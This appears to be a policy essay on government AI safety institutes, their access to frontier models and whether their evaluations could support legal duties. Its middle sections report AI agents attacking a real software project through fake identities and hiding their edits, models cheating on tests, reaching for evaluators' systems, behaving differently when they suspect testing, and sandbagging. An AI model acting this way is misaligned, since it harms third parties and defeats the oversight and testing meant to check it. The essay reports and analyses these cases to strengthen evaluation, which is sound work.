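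The only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. There is better evidence for OpenAI, which has since confirmed that AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, but that is the time between Politico's story and the Telegraph's story about the reversal, so it may be a poor measure of how long the testers went without a model. Mythos 5.1 had come out more than three weeks before Politico's story.

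Whichever version of events is right, an institute abroad needs the consent of both the company and the host state, and either can withdraw it overnight. Earlier promises did not protect AISI. Its 2024 agreement with the American institute covered sharing access to models, and in September 2025 the two governments committed to "advancing the partnership" between their institutes, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported. Britain also had means of persuasion that Kenya could not count on, including a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland, which Narayan said helped. Even Narayan, asked whether the arrangement would last, said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

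### Reasons to refuse, and AISI's own incident

Companies and host states have legitimate reasons for refusing testers access. A tester who reads a company's training records learns trade secrets and may later work for a competitor. AISI recruits partly from technology companies, and its staff can also leave to join them.

National security is a harder objection to answer. A model that can find security holes in American software would be useful to a foreign intelligence service, and AISI works closely with Britain's security agencies. In 2024 AISI argued that state testers could draw on national security expertise that others lack. Access to that expertise makes them better testers, but it also gives other governments more reason to hesitate before sharing a model with them.

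The third worry is leaks and accidents, and one example comes from AISI itself. In late July 2026, its staff ran seven models on two practice networks, 122 times in total, to compare the networks. To measure the models' full ability, they had given the agents internet access and had the developers' cyber filters switched off. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

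In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Another agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left.

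AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of a sealed environment. The set-up was partly to blame, because in a number of runs a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the agent's limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and its security team noticed only on 28 July, three days after the first of the actions, when data began leaving through the anonymity network Tor. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August and found no evidence of resulting harm, though it admitted that several cases had come close to causing it.

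AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. With support from the National Cyber Security Centre, it tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. By 1 October it could resume most testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

The incident doesn't show that government testers are especially careless. The three break-ins that Anthropic found all happened in a test environment run by a private firm, Irregular, and OpenAI reported a similar failure there. AISI also caught its own mistake and published a detailed account within a week. Still, the incident strengthens the case for attaching conditions to access. Anthropic now requires outside testers to use hardened environments with no internet access and to monitor tests continuously, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes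 model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

These conditions are sensible, but they have drawbacks. A sealed environment is less like the conditions a real attacker works in, and a small institute may struggle to meet the security requirements. It is also awkward for a company to decide who is fit to examine it, even if it decides fairly.

### Whether a legal right would reach companies abroad

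The obvious remedy is a law that gives institutes the right to test models. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) argued that the UK had expertise and speed but lacked enforcement power, and that Europe should combine all three. If institutes had this right, a company could no longer withhold just the model it was most worried about, and companies that cooperate would not be at a disadvantage against those that refuse. On 21 September, three days before Politico's story, 22 leaders signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which asks for compulsory pre-release testing by evaluators with "sufficient access".

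Britain has been slow to act on this. The governing Labour Party promised in its manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by December 2025 (LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, 2025). A year later Burnham, the prime minister, was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

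A British law would have some power over American companies, because Parliament could forbid them to sell a model in Britain unless AISI had tested it. The EU's AI Act already gives the AI Office similar power over models on the European market. But Mythos 5.1 was not on sale in Britain, so a ban on selling it there would have put no pressure on its developer. The same is true of a model that a company uses only inside its offices in California. Parliament could go further and bar a company from doing any business in Britain unless it gave AISI access to all its models, including unreleased ones. That would be a much stronger threat, but British customers would lose a lot if a company refused and the ban took effect.

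Even a legal right to access might fail if the host state objected. A company that received a British order to hand over a model and an American order to keep it at home would have to break one of them. It would probably obey the government with power over its headquarters, staff and most of its computers. In June Anthropic cut off all its users, Americans included, to comply with a directive about foreigners. A legal right would therefore help AISI much more against a reluctant company than against a reluctant White House.

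To close that gap, the host state would have to promise other governments that it would admit their testers, or at least a joint team, as some arms control treaties already require for privately owned plants. The promise could address American concerns by, for example, giving the host state's own testers a fixed number of days with a new model first and keeping the most sensitive tests on the company's premises. But the US government would have to agree, and in September 2026 President Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

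## Whether the institutes' measurements could carry legal consequences

Even if an institute gets the model it asked for, with the safeguards off and plenty of time to test it, a company that can't release the model because of the result will hire experts to attack the test, and the regulator will have to defend it. At the moment, a regulator could probably defend a finding that a model has done something dangerous, but would have a much harder time defending a finding that a model is safe or falls just to one side of a threshold.

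Breath tests for drunk driving work in court because two well-maintained machines give nearly the same reading for the same driver, engineers know how far a reading is likely to be off, crash statistics link alcohol in the body to accidents, and drivers can do very little to fool the machine. To carry legal consequences, an evaluation of a model would also need to produce consistent results across laboratories, have a known error, measure something linked to real harm, and be hard to game.

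### What happened when the institutes tested together

The best evidence on whether different laboratories' measurements would agree comes from the network's three joint testing exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first in November 2024, according to NIST's fact sheet on the San Francisco meeting. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model with published weights, on academic knowledge, several languages, and whether it made up facts missing from a text supplied with the question.

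Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise, in February 2025. Nine members tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Members learned from the early exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes", a line quoted in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. This sensitivity to method is a problem for anyone who wants to attach a legal duty to a test score.

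The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) announced the third exercise in July 2025. This exercise was the largest of the three and moved from testing chatbots to testing agents. Nine members took part again. The United States does not appear among the participants in either of the two later exercises, so they provide no evidence about whether American results would match other members' results.

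Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two anonymised models worked as agents with simulated tools, in nine languages. Two other models acted as judges, and human annotators checked their verdicts. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sets out what counted as a pass. When a user asked for a fake passport, the agent had to refuse. When an otherwise harmless file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, the agent had to ignore the instruction without refusing the user's original task.

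The pass rate in English was about 40 percent, slightly higher than the overall rate in the other languages. The best rate in any language was about 57 percent for one model and 35 percent for the other. Some combinations of model and risk had reached about 99 percent in the earlier, conversational exercise. The organisers called the new figures indicative because the dataset was small. UK AISI puts it at roughly 1,500 tasks, but Seah and colleagues' counts add up to 158 tasks in English, and most of the rest are translations of those.

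The clearest disagreement was between the judge models and the human annotators. One judge reached a different verdict from the annotators in about 23 percent of cases and the other in about 28 percent, and in most languages the judges were more lenient. Because the errors mostly go one way, they don't average out, and an institute that relied on a judge model would tend to score agents as safer than one that used human graders. Some of the inconsistency may not be error. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*, which describes a later test, attributes it to differing opinions about a task and its context. More testing can't settle that kind of disagreement, because somebody has to decide what counts as a leak.

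The British institute led the part on cybersecurity. Testers from the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models on two public sets of hacking problems, first with a common set-up and then with each institute changing different settings. Letting an agent use up to 5 million tokens (fragments of words) instead of 2.5 million added almost no successes, and changing a single tool or prompt had no significant effect. But one model got worse as the testers raised the temperature, a setting that makes output more random, while the other barely changed. The models also ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, so their true success rates may have been higher.

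Chemists check whether laboratories agree by sending each one part of the same sample and publishing how far the results spread. The cybersecurity testers' first runs came close to this, but UK AISI's summary gives no figure for how well the three institutes' scores matched. A regulator would want that figure, and the network could get it fairly easily, since it can test open models without permission.

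The network's July 2026 guidance addresses several causes of disagreement. According to AISI, it advises evaluators to define their objective first, then choose benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that suit it. To make results comparable, they should pay attention to the settings used to generate a model's answers and the criteria used to score them. They should repeat and improve elicitation until the test measures what the objective requires, and keep appropriate logs throughout.

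In a legal dispute, record keeping may matter most, because a company's experts can't check a score without the transcripts and settings behind it. In an essay published around the same time, the Canadian institute argued for as much openness as possible while withholding dangerous biological or cyber test data and details of successful jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). Courts already have procedures for hearing trade secrets in private, so keeping this material from the public seems manageable.

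The members wrote the guidance to help third-party evaluators do good work. The bigger limitation is that two evaluators could follow all of it and still choose different benchmarks and settings. Somebody, perhaps a formal standards body, would have to specify these before anyone could expect two institutes to get the same score.

### Measurement error at a threshold

Even when two institutes use identical methods, chance alone can put one's score for a model above a legal threshold and the other's below it. Suppose a duty begins when a model succeeds at 50 percent of a certain kind of task, and one model's true success rate is 52 percent, so the duty applies to its developer. If an institute tests the model on 100 independent tasks, the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the score and the true rate, is the square root of 0.52 × 0.48 / 100, or about 5 percentage points.

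The true rate is only 0.4 standard errors above the line, so the institute's score will fall above the line about 66 percent of the time and below it about 34 percent of the time. If a second institute runs its own 100 tasks, the two scores will fall on opposite sides of the line about 45 percent of the time (2 × 0.66 × 0.34), even though neither institute has made a mistake.

With 2,500 tasks, the standard error falls to about 1 point. The true rate is then two standard errors above the line, and the institutes disagree only 4 to 5 percent of the time. But cutting the error by a factor of five takes 25 times as many tasks, and the tasks have to be independent, so translating 158 tasks into nine languages doesn't provide the equivalent of 1,500 tasks.

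Now suppose the second institute is worse at elicitation, so it gets the model to succeed at only 42 percent of the tasks. This 10-point difference is larger than the chance error in both versions of the test.

| Independent tasks | Standard error | Institutes disagree, same elicitation | Institutes disagree, 10-point elicitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 5 points | About 45% | About 64% |
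| 2,500 | About 1 point | 4 to 5% | About 98% |

The larger test makes the disagreement worse because each institute now measures its own set-up very precisely, and the two set-ups really do produce different results. Spending money on more tasks before agreeing on elicitation would be a mistake.

A 10-point gap is quite plausible. AISI tests models on a simulated 32-step attack, with a limit of up to 100 million tokens. The newest models kept making rapid progress after their first million, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. An institute with a small computing budget would have stopped the test before seeing much of what those models could do. The token limit made little difference in the network's joint exercise, but the models tested there were much weaker.

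Legislators face a deeper difficulty because a model has no single true rate independent of the test set-up. The network's members agreed in February 2026 that the right approach depends on the objective, which may require measuring best-case performance or performance under expected real-world use. A law would have to specify which to measure, and probably also the tools, computing budget and number of attempts. A rule aimed at well-funded attackers would need to set a larger computing budget than one aimed at ordinary misuse.

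Real tests are often smaller than either version of the example. AISI reported that one version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and an earlier version in 3 of 10. If the attempts are treated as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 31 to 83 percent for the newer version and about 11 to 60 percent for the earlier one. If the law set the threshold at a 50 percent success rate, these results couldn't establish whether either version was above or below it. But if the law covered any model that could carry out the attack at all, a single genuine success would be enough, and both versions had several.

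### From a score to a harm

Even a precise score is of little legal use if nobody knows how it relates to damage in the world. A model that takes over a simulated company on one of AISI's practice networks has clearly learned something useful to criminals, but a real company may have people watching for intruders. The Decoder reported that AISI was building harder tests with active defences. Once every strong model gets full marks, as OpenAI's best models did on the hardest practice network, the test can't rank them, and a threshold based on it no longer separates one generation from the next.

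The link is weaker still in biology, where nobody can run the dangerous experiment, so developers use substitutes. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's report of the model's test results, describes trials in which teams used the model on demanding research problems. In one trial, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for a previous model. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

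Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the next biology threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher number would have triggered it. A company can reasonably weigh a dozen indicators and make a judgement, but the lack of a stated number matters a lot in law. If a regulator made the same kind of judgement, a competitor it had treated differently could ask a court why, and saying that it had considered all the evidence would be a weak answer. The evidence is also weak because it relies on participants' statements about what they could have done without help, rather than on a comparison group that attempted the work unaided.

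A legal threshold needs a theory of harm, because a developer will ask why it is set at 50 percent and not 60. The network can reasonably leave open whether every evaluation needs one, since its members measure many things for many purposes.

### Gaming and evaluation awareness

If a score triggers a legal duty, the developer also has a reason to try to change the score. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's own warning that existing safety evaluations can be easy to manipulate and hard to reproduce, and that reordering the answer options can change the results. A developer could train its model on tasks that resemble the test, or submit a different version from the one it sells. Keeping the test questions secret would help with the first problem, and checking that the tested model is the one being sold would help with the second.

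Gaming by the model is harder to guard against. AISI has found models cheating in its evaluations, and it treats the rates it detects as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. In one cyber test that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. Cheating can inflate an ability score, for example when a model finds the answers instead of solving the problem. Testers can catch some cheating by reading transcripts, but this takes skilled staff a lot of time.

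Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is a more serious problem. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) presented results from the institute's pre-release testing. The accompanying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), said that several properties that let humans or other software keep track of an AI system were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

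A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and there is some evidence that it does in the latest models. In Anthropic's automated audits, reviewers who examined Mythos 5.2's internal states concluded in 43 percent of transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

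*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that suggests how much telling a model it is being tested can change its score. On a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34 percent of runs. The rate dropped to 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice called it very tentative. Still, the 27-point drop for Fable 5.2 is several times the chance error in a test of 100 tasks.

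A model's belief that it is being tested can also make it behave worse. After the July incident in which Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public project, AISI staff recreated the situation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advised evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation. That seems right, particularly for a regulator, since developers could otherwise excuse bad behaviour by saying the model thought it was being tested.

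A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual because someone is watching, or worse because it believes nothing is real. An evaluator who doesn't know the direction of the error can't correct for it. AISI and Anthropic have already run into this problem. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model in their follow-up tests, but they disagreed about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they noticed the test. Improved training would mean the newer models are safer, but if they noticed the test, nobody knows whether they are.

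Good results are harder to fake on tests of ability than on tests of behaviour, because a model can't pass a hard test just by trying to look good. But it can fail one on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic has acknowledged that a model could lower its performance on a test of dangerous abilities, either because a human instructed it to or by its own choice, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Anthropic now builds some tests from real internal transcripts to make them more lifelike, but it doesn't think realism alone will solve the problem.

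### How little current evidence can rule out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a useful test of what the best available evidence can support. It argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend. It also listed limitations, including that "evaluation awareness" (models recognising that they are being tested) "may be more prevalent than we believe".

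In October, three METR researchers assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They thought the conclusion was probably right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They were much less persuaded by Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

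This review was fairly lightweight and covered a single internal document. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication, though it redacted nothing. A deeper investigation might have found stronger evidence, or more problems. But Anthropic knows its own models better than any institute does, and it still could not convince friendly outsiders on the central point. An institute with a few weeks of access is unlikely to do better.

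The next month METR reviewed another part of the report, this time with extensive access to Anthropic's unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For a later internal model, METR estimated that AI was speeding up the company's AI research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, according to thezvi. A legal threshold set at a doubling of research speed would fall within that range.

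### Acting on uncertain tests

Regulators in other fields routinely act on uncertain tests, and they have two main ways of doing it. One is to add a safety margin. To set a safe daily intake for a food additive, toxicologists usually take the highest dose that did no harm to animals and divide it by 100. The other is to put the burden of proof on the company. A drug company has to show that its medicine works and that the benefits justify the risks. If the trials are inconclusive, the medicine stays off the market, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous.

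In the worked example, suppose the developer must show with 95 percent confidence that its model is below the 50 percent line. In a test of 100 tasks, the model would have to score 41 percent or less. A model with a true rate of 52 percent would pass only about 2 percent of the time. But a model with a true rate of 45 percent, which is below the line, would pass only about a quarter of the time. With 2,500 tasks, the passing score rises to about 48 percent, and that model would almost always pass. A developer confident that its model is below the line would therefore have a reason to pay for the larger test.

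A margin for measurement error can favour either the party being tested or the public, and somebody has to choose which. Police in England and Wales have traditionally prosecuted drivers only from 40 micrograms, though the legal breath limit is 35, so that nobody innocent is convicted because of machine error. The food margin protects the public instead, and most people would presumably want the same for a model that might help someone attack a power grid.

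The difficulty is justifying the size of the margin. The margin in the example covers only chance error. If poor elicitation could hide another 10 points, the passing score in the larger test would have to fall from 48 to about 38 percent. Toxicologists can defend dividing by 100 because they have long experience of how much species and individuals differ, but nobody has comparable experience of how much a model's behaviour changes when it detects a test. The size of that change also seems to vary from one release to the next.

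Putting the burden of proof on the developer deals with this better, because the regulator doesn't need to know the size of the error. But it could amount to a ban. If a law required developers to rule out misalignment with confidence, Anthropic would have failed on METR's assessment, even though it had scored highest when Stelling and colleagues compared companies' safety frameworks. Some people would welcome that result, but governments that want frontier development to continue would have to let developers prove something weaker, for example that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if its aims are bad. METR's reviewers found roughly that argument persuasive for the July models, but it gets weaker as models become more capable.

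A regulator could act sooner on a finding that a model has a capability than on a finding that it lacks one. If a model has broken into a realistic network, and human reviewers have read the transcript and found no cheating or broken equipment, the model has that capability. Better elicitation would only raise the score, and sandbagging can't explain a success. Such a finding could support a legal duty today, whatever the duty is. If a model failed to break in, its developer would still have to show that the testers had tried hard enough.

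## How test methods could become law

Several laws now allow a regulator to impose duties based on an institute's findings. The European Union's AI Act, which the AI Office has begun to enforce, gives a regulator the most room to do this. But none of these laws specifies a particular test, and the United States has no federal statute on frontier models that a test could be added to.

### From guidance to a duty in Europe

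Suppose that in early 2027 the institutes agree on a full written method for the hypothetical test in which a model tries to break into twenty practice networks. The method covers how to build the networks, how many attempts and how much computing time to allow, how to document elicitation, and what to log. At this stage it is only guidance, so developers can ignore it.

The institutes would then normally take the method to a formal standards body. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share a committee on AI. Only national standards bodies vote there, so an institute would have to persuade one of them, such as the British Standards Institution, to propose the method. Experts would draft a text and the national bodies would comment on it. It passes if two-thirds of the full members voting are in favour and no more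 than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, so this one would be published around 2030, and following it would be voluntary.

A test method could gain legal effect in the EU if the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it at the European Commission's request and the Commission listed it in the EU's Official Journal as a harmonised standard. Under the provisions reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, a company that complies with a harmonised standard enjoys a "presumption of conformity", which means the AI Office must start by assuming that the company has met the duties the standard covers. Companies would not strictly have to run the test, but one that followed neither the standard nor an approved code of practice would have to show a regulator with the power to fine it that it complied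 by some other adequate means.

Existing law may offer a faster route. It requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The AI Office could argue well before 2030 that a method is the state of the art if ten governments have published it and their institutes use it. A company could reply that a protocol isn't "standardised" until a standards body has adopted it. Both readings seem reasonable, and no court has ruled on which is correct.

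In the meantime, companies can rely on the Code of Practice of July 2025, whose safety chapter is more specific about testing than the Act. Signatories must elicit a model's capabilities as well as a realistic attacker could. They must also normally bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. Each company still defines and justifies its own limits on acceptable risk. A test method from the institutes could therefore standardize how models are scored without determining what a company must do at a given score.

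Delay in the standards bodies is a serious problem. They were so late with standards for the AI Act's high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, that the EU postponed the rules themselves. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the main high-risk rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver, so it could bypass them for frontier models too.

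A cyber test would also become outdated over three years. OpenAI's best models already complete AISI's hardest practice network every time, so a standard that fixed today's tasks would be useless when it was published. The standard could instead set out the procedure and let the institutes keep replacing the tasks, but some legal systems make that difficult. American federal regulations, for example, can adopt only a specific edition of an outside document, because otherwise a private body could change the law by revising its own text. A developer that failed a new set of tasks might argue that the institutes had changed the law by replacing the old ones.

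Information security offers an encouraging precedent. In 1993 Britain's trade department published a code of practice for protecting company data. The British Standards Institution turned it into a national standard in 1995, and ISO and IEC adopted it in 2000 through a fast-track procedure for existing texts. Its successors now appear in contracts worldwide. But the code mostly covered management habits, which change much more slowly than the abilities of AI models.

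### Purchasing, market access and recognition

Governments can also impose a test by requiring it for products they buy. American federal agencies that protect sensitive data with encryption must use products that have passed tests under a NIST standard called FIPS 140. Accredited private laboratories do the testing, and NIST runs the scheme jointly with the Canadian government. Private buyers can ignore the standard, but the federal market is big enough that many suppliers get their products certified. ISO and IEC based an international standard on NIST's, and in 2019 NIST switched to the international text.

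A similar scheme for frontier models would suit NIST's own AI centre. It would probably need no new statute, since governments have wide freedom to choose what they buy. But a developer that refused would lose only government sales, and a purchasing rule wouldn't apply to a model the company keeps for itself.

A condition on market access is stronger, because a company that fails it loses private customers as well. The Commission can now evaluate models and restrict their access to the European market, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office has to find a problem before the Commission can restrict access, so companies don't need a licence for every release. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that it took the EU months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the American export control orders.

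Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's tests or certificates as their own, which would spare developers from repeating the same test in each country. The closest arrangement within the network is a partnership on AI security that Britain and Canada renewed in October 2026. According to the joint statement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, the two governments will work on interoperable standards "to enable recognition", share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

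The British and Canadian institutes did not promise to accept each other's results, and for now such a promise would mean little, because no British law requires a test that a Canadian certificate could satisfy. Recognition also depends on evidence that the two institutes would reach the same result, and the network has not yet published a figure for this agreement from its joint exercises. The partnership is most useful as a cheap way to produce that figure before either country needs it.

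### Whether the network's guidance counts as an international standard

Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that regulates a product must base its rules on a relevant international standard, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. If the government follows the standard, other members must presume that its rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though they can try to prove otherwise. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. In a trade dispute with the United States, a European test that copied an ISO standard would be easier to defend than one the Commission had invented.

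The network's own guidance probably would not qualify as an international standard under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. The agreement defines an international body as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body applied this rule to a group of countries that had agreed on a definition of "dolphin-safe" tuna. It found that the group was not open, because new countries could join only by invitation and the existing parties had to agree on each invitation by consensus. The safety institutes' network has ten members and no admission procedure, so it is probably not open either.

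The same method would have a far better claim if ISO and IEC published it word for word. It would also have to get past more governments, including China's, because the Chinese standards body votes on the AI committee. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, is another open forum. Its security group has gone from eight work items on AI agents to 25 in a year, Biometric Update reports, and 29 of the 42 national delegations at its June meeting came from countries that borrow from the World Bank. These bodies work more slowly than a group of ten, but countries outside the group have more reason to accept the result.

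The trade agreement may not apply, though, because it covers goods. A model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service, and the WTO's services agreement only requires judges to take account of international standards. A government could also defend a test of cyber or biological abilities on national security grounds. Becoming an ISO standard would therefore give a test method from the network some legal protection, but probably less than a standard for physical goods gets.

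### The laws that could take up a method

Four laws are the most likely to use such a method. All four use compute to decide which models they cover, and California's and New York's also test the developer's revenue.

| Law | Who is covered | Testing required | Maximum penalty | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | State-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Information requests since August; no fines |
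| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Risk assessment under the company's own published framework | $1 million per violation | No penalty appears to be public |
| New York RAISE Act | Broadly as in California | Broadly as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
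| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers of leading models above 10^26 operations | Risk assessment and mitigation over the model's life, with results sent to the ministry | 30 million won, about $20,000 | Grace period of at least a year on fines |

California's SB 53 leaves developers free to choose their tests. Their published frameworks must describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practices, so a developer would have to address a test that ISO had adopted, but it could say that it had considered the test and preferred its own. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for the law separate from its own safety policy, and worries that companies will give the state one document while following another.

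Korea's law looks stronger as written because it covers a model's whole life and provides a legal basis for the country's safety institute. The ministry could ask for test results in a format the network had agreed on. But a $20,000 fine is negligible to a company that spends billions on training, so compliance depends on developers caring about their standing in Korea.

Only the European law has produced any visible enforcement. The AI Office's powers took effect on 2 August, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and describes two groups of them. One group went to developers of advanced models and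 concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

The questions about outside evaluation are closest to the network's work. The responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Office had asked companies how they used external experts, and that the Act required such testing for very capable models (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). A regulator that asks whether a company has had its model properly tested needs some idea of what proper testing is, and the network's guidance is an obvious source.

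The AI Office has few people to judge the answers. It employs about 125 staff, and Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told AFP that this was nowhere near enough (The New Indian Express). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. The other institutes could lend some of that capacity, but the AI Office would still have to make the legal decision.

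### Washington's voluntary process and the industry's own body

In the United States, federal review of new models is voluntary under Executive Order 14409. The government can still restrict models, as it did in June with export controls on Anthropic's models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). The paper cites two legal scholars who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent and less stable than ordinary rules.

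The Commerce Department could in theory make an export licence depend on a named test, which would make that test method binding almost immediately. But a restriction that ends in a private negotiation leaves other developers with no test to prepare for.

The White House Accord could create more regular demand for test methods, since its signatories need outside auditors by the end of December and minimum standards for their internal controls a month later. These standards cover matters such as who monitors a model in training, and do not have to include any tests. But an auditor who has to sign off on a company's monitoring will want an accepted method to measure it against, and the network has published one for free.

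The auditors may instead use methods that the industry has written. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be modelled on FINRA, the self-regulator of American stockbrokers. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

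李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays reporting by The Information, gives the most detailed account. The White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but slowed down after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new AI rules. It then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. The companies hope to launch the authority at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, work out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors.

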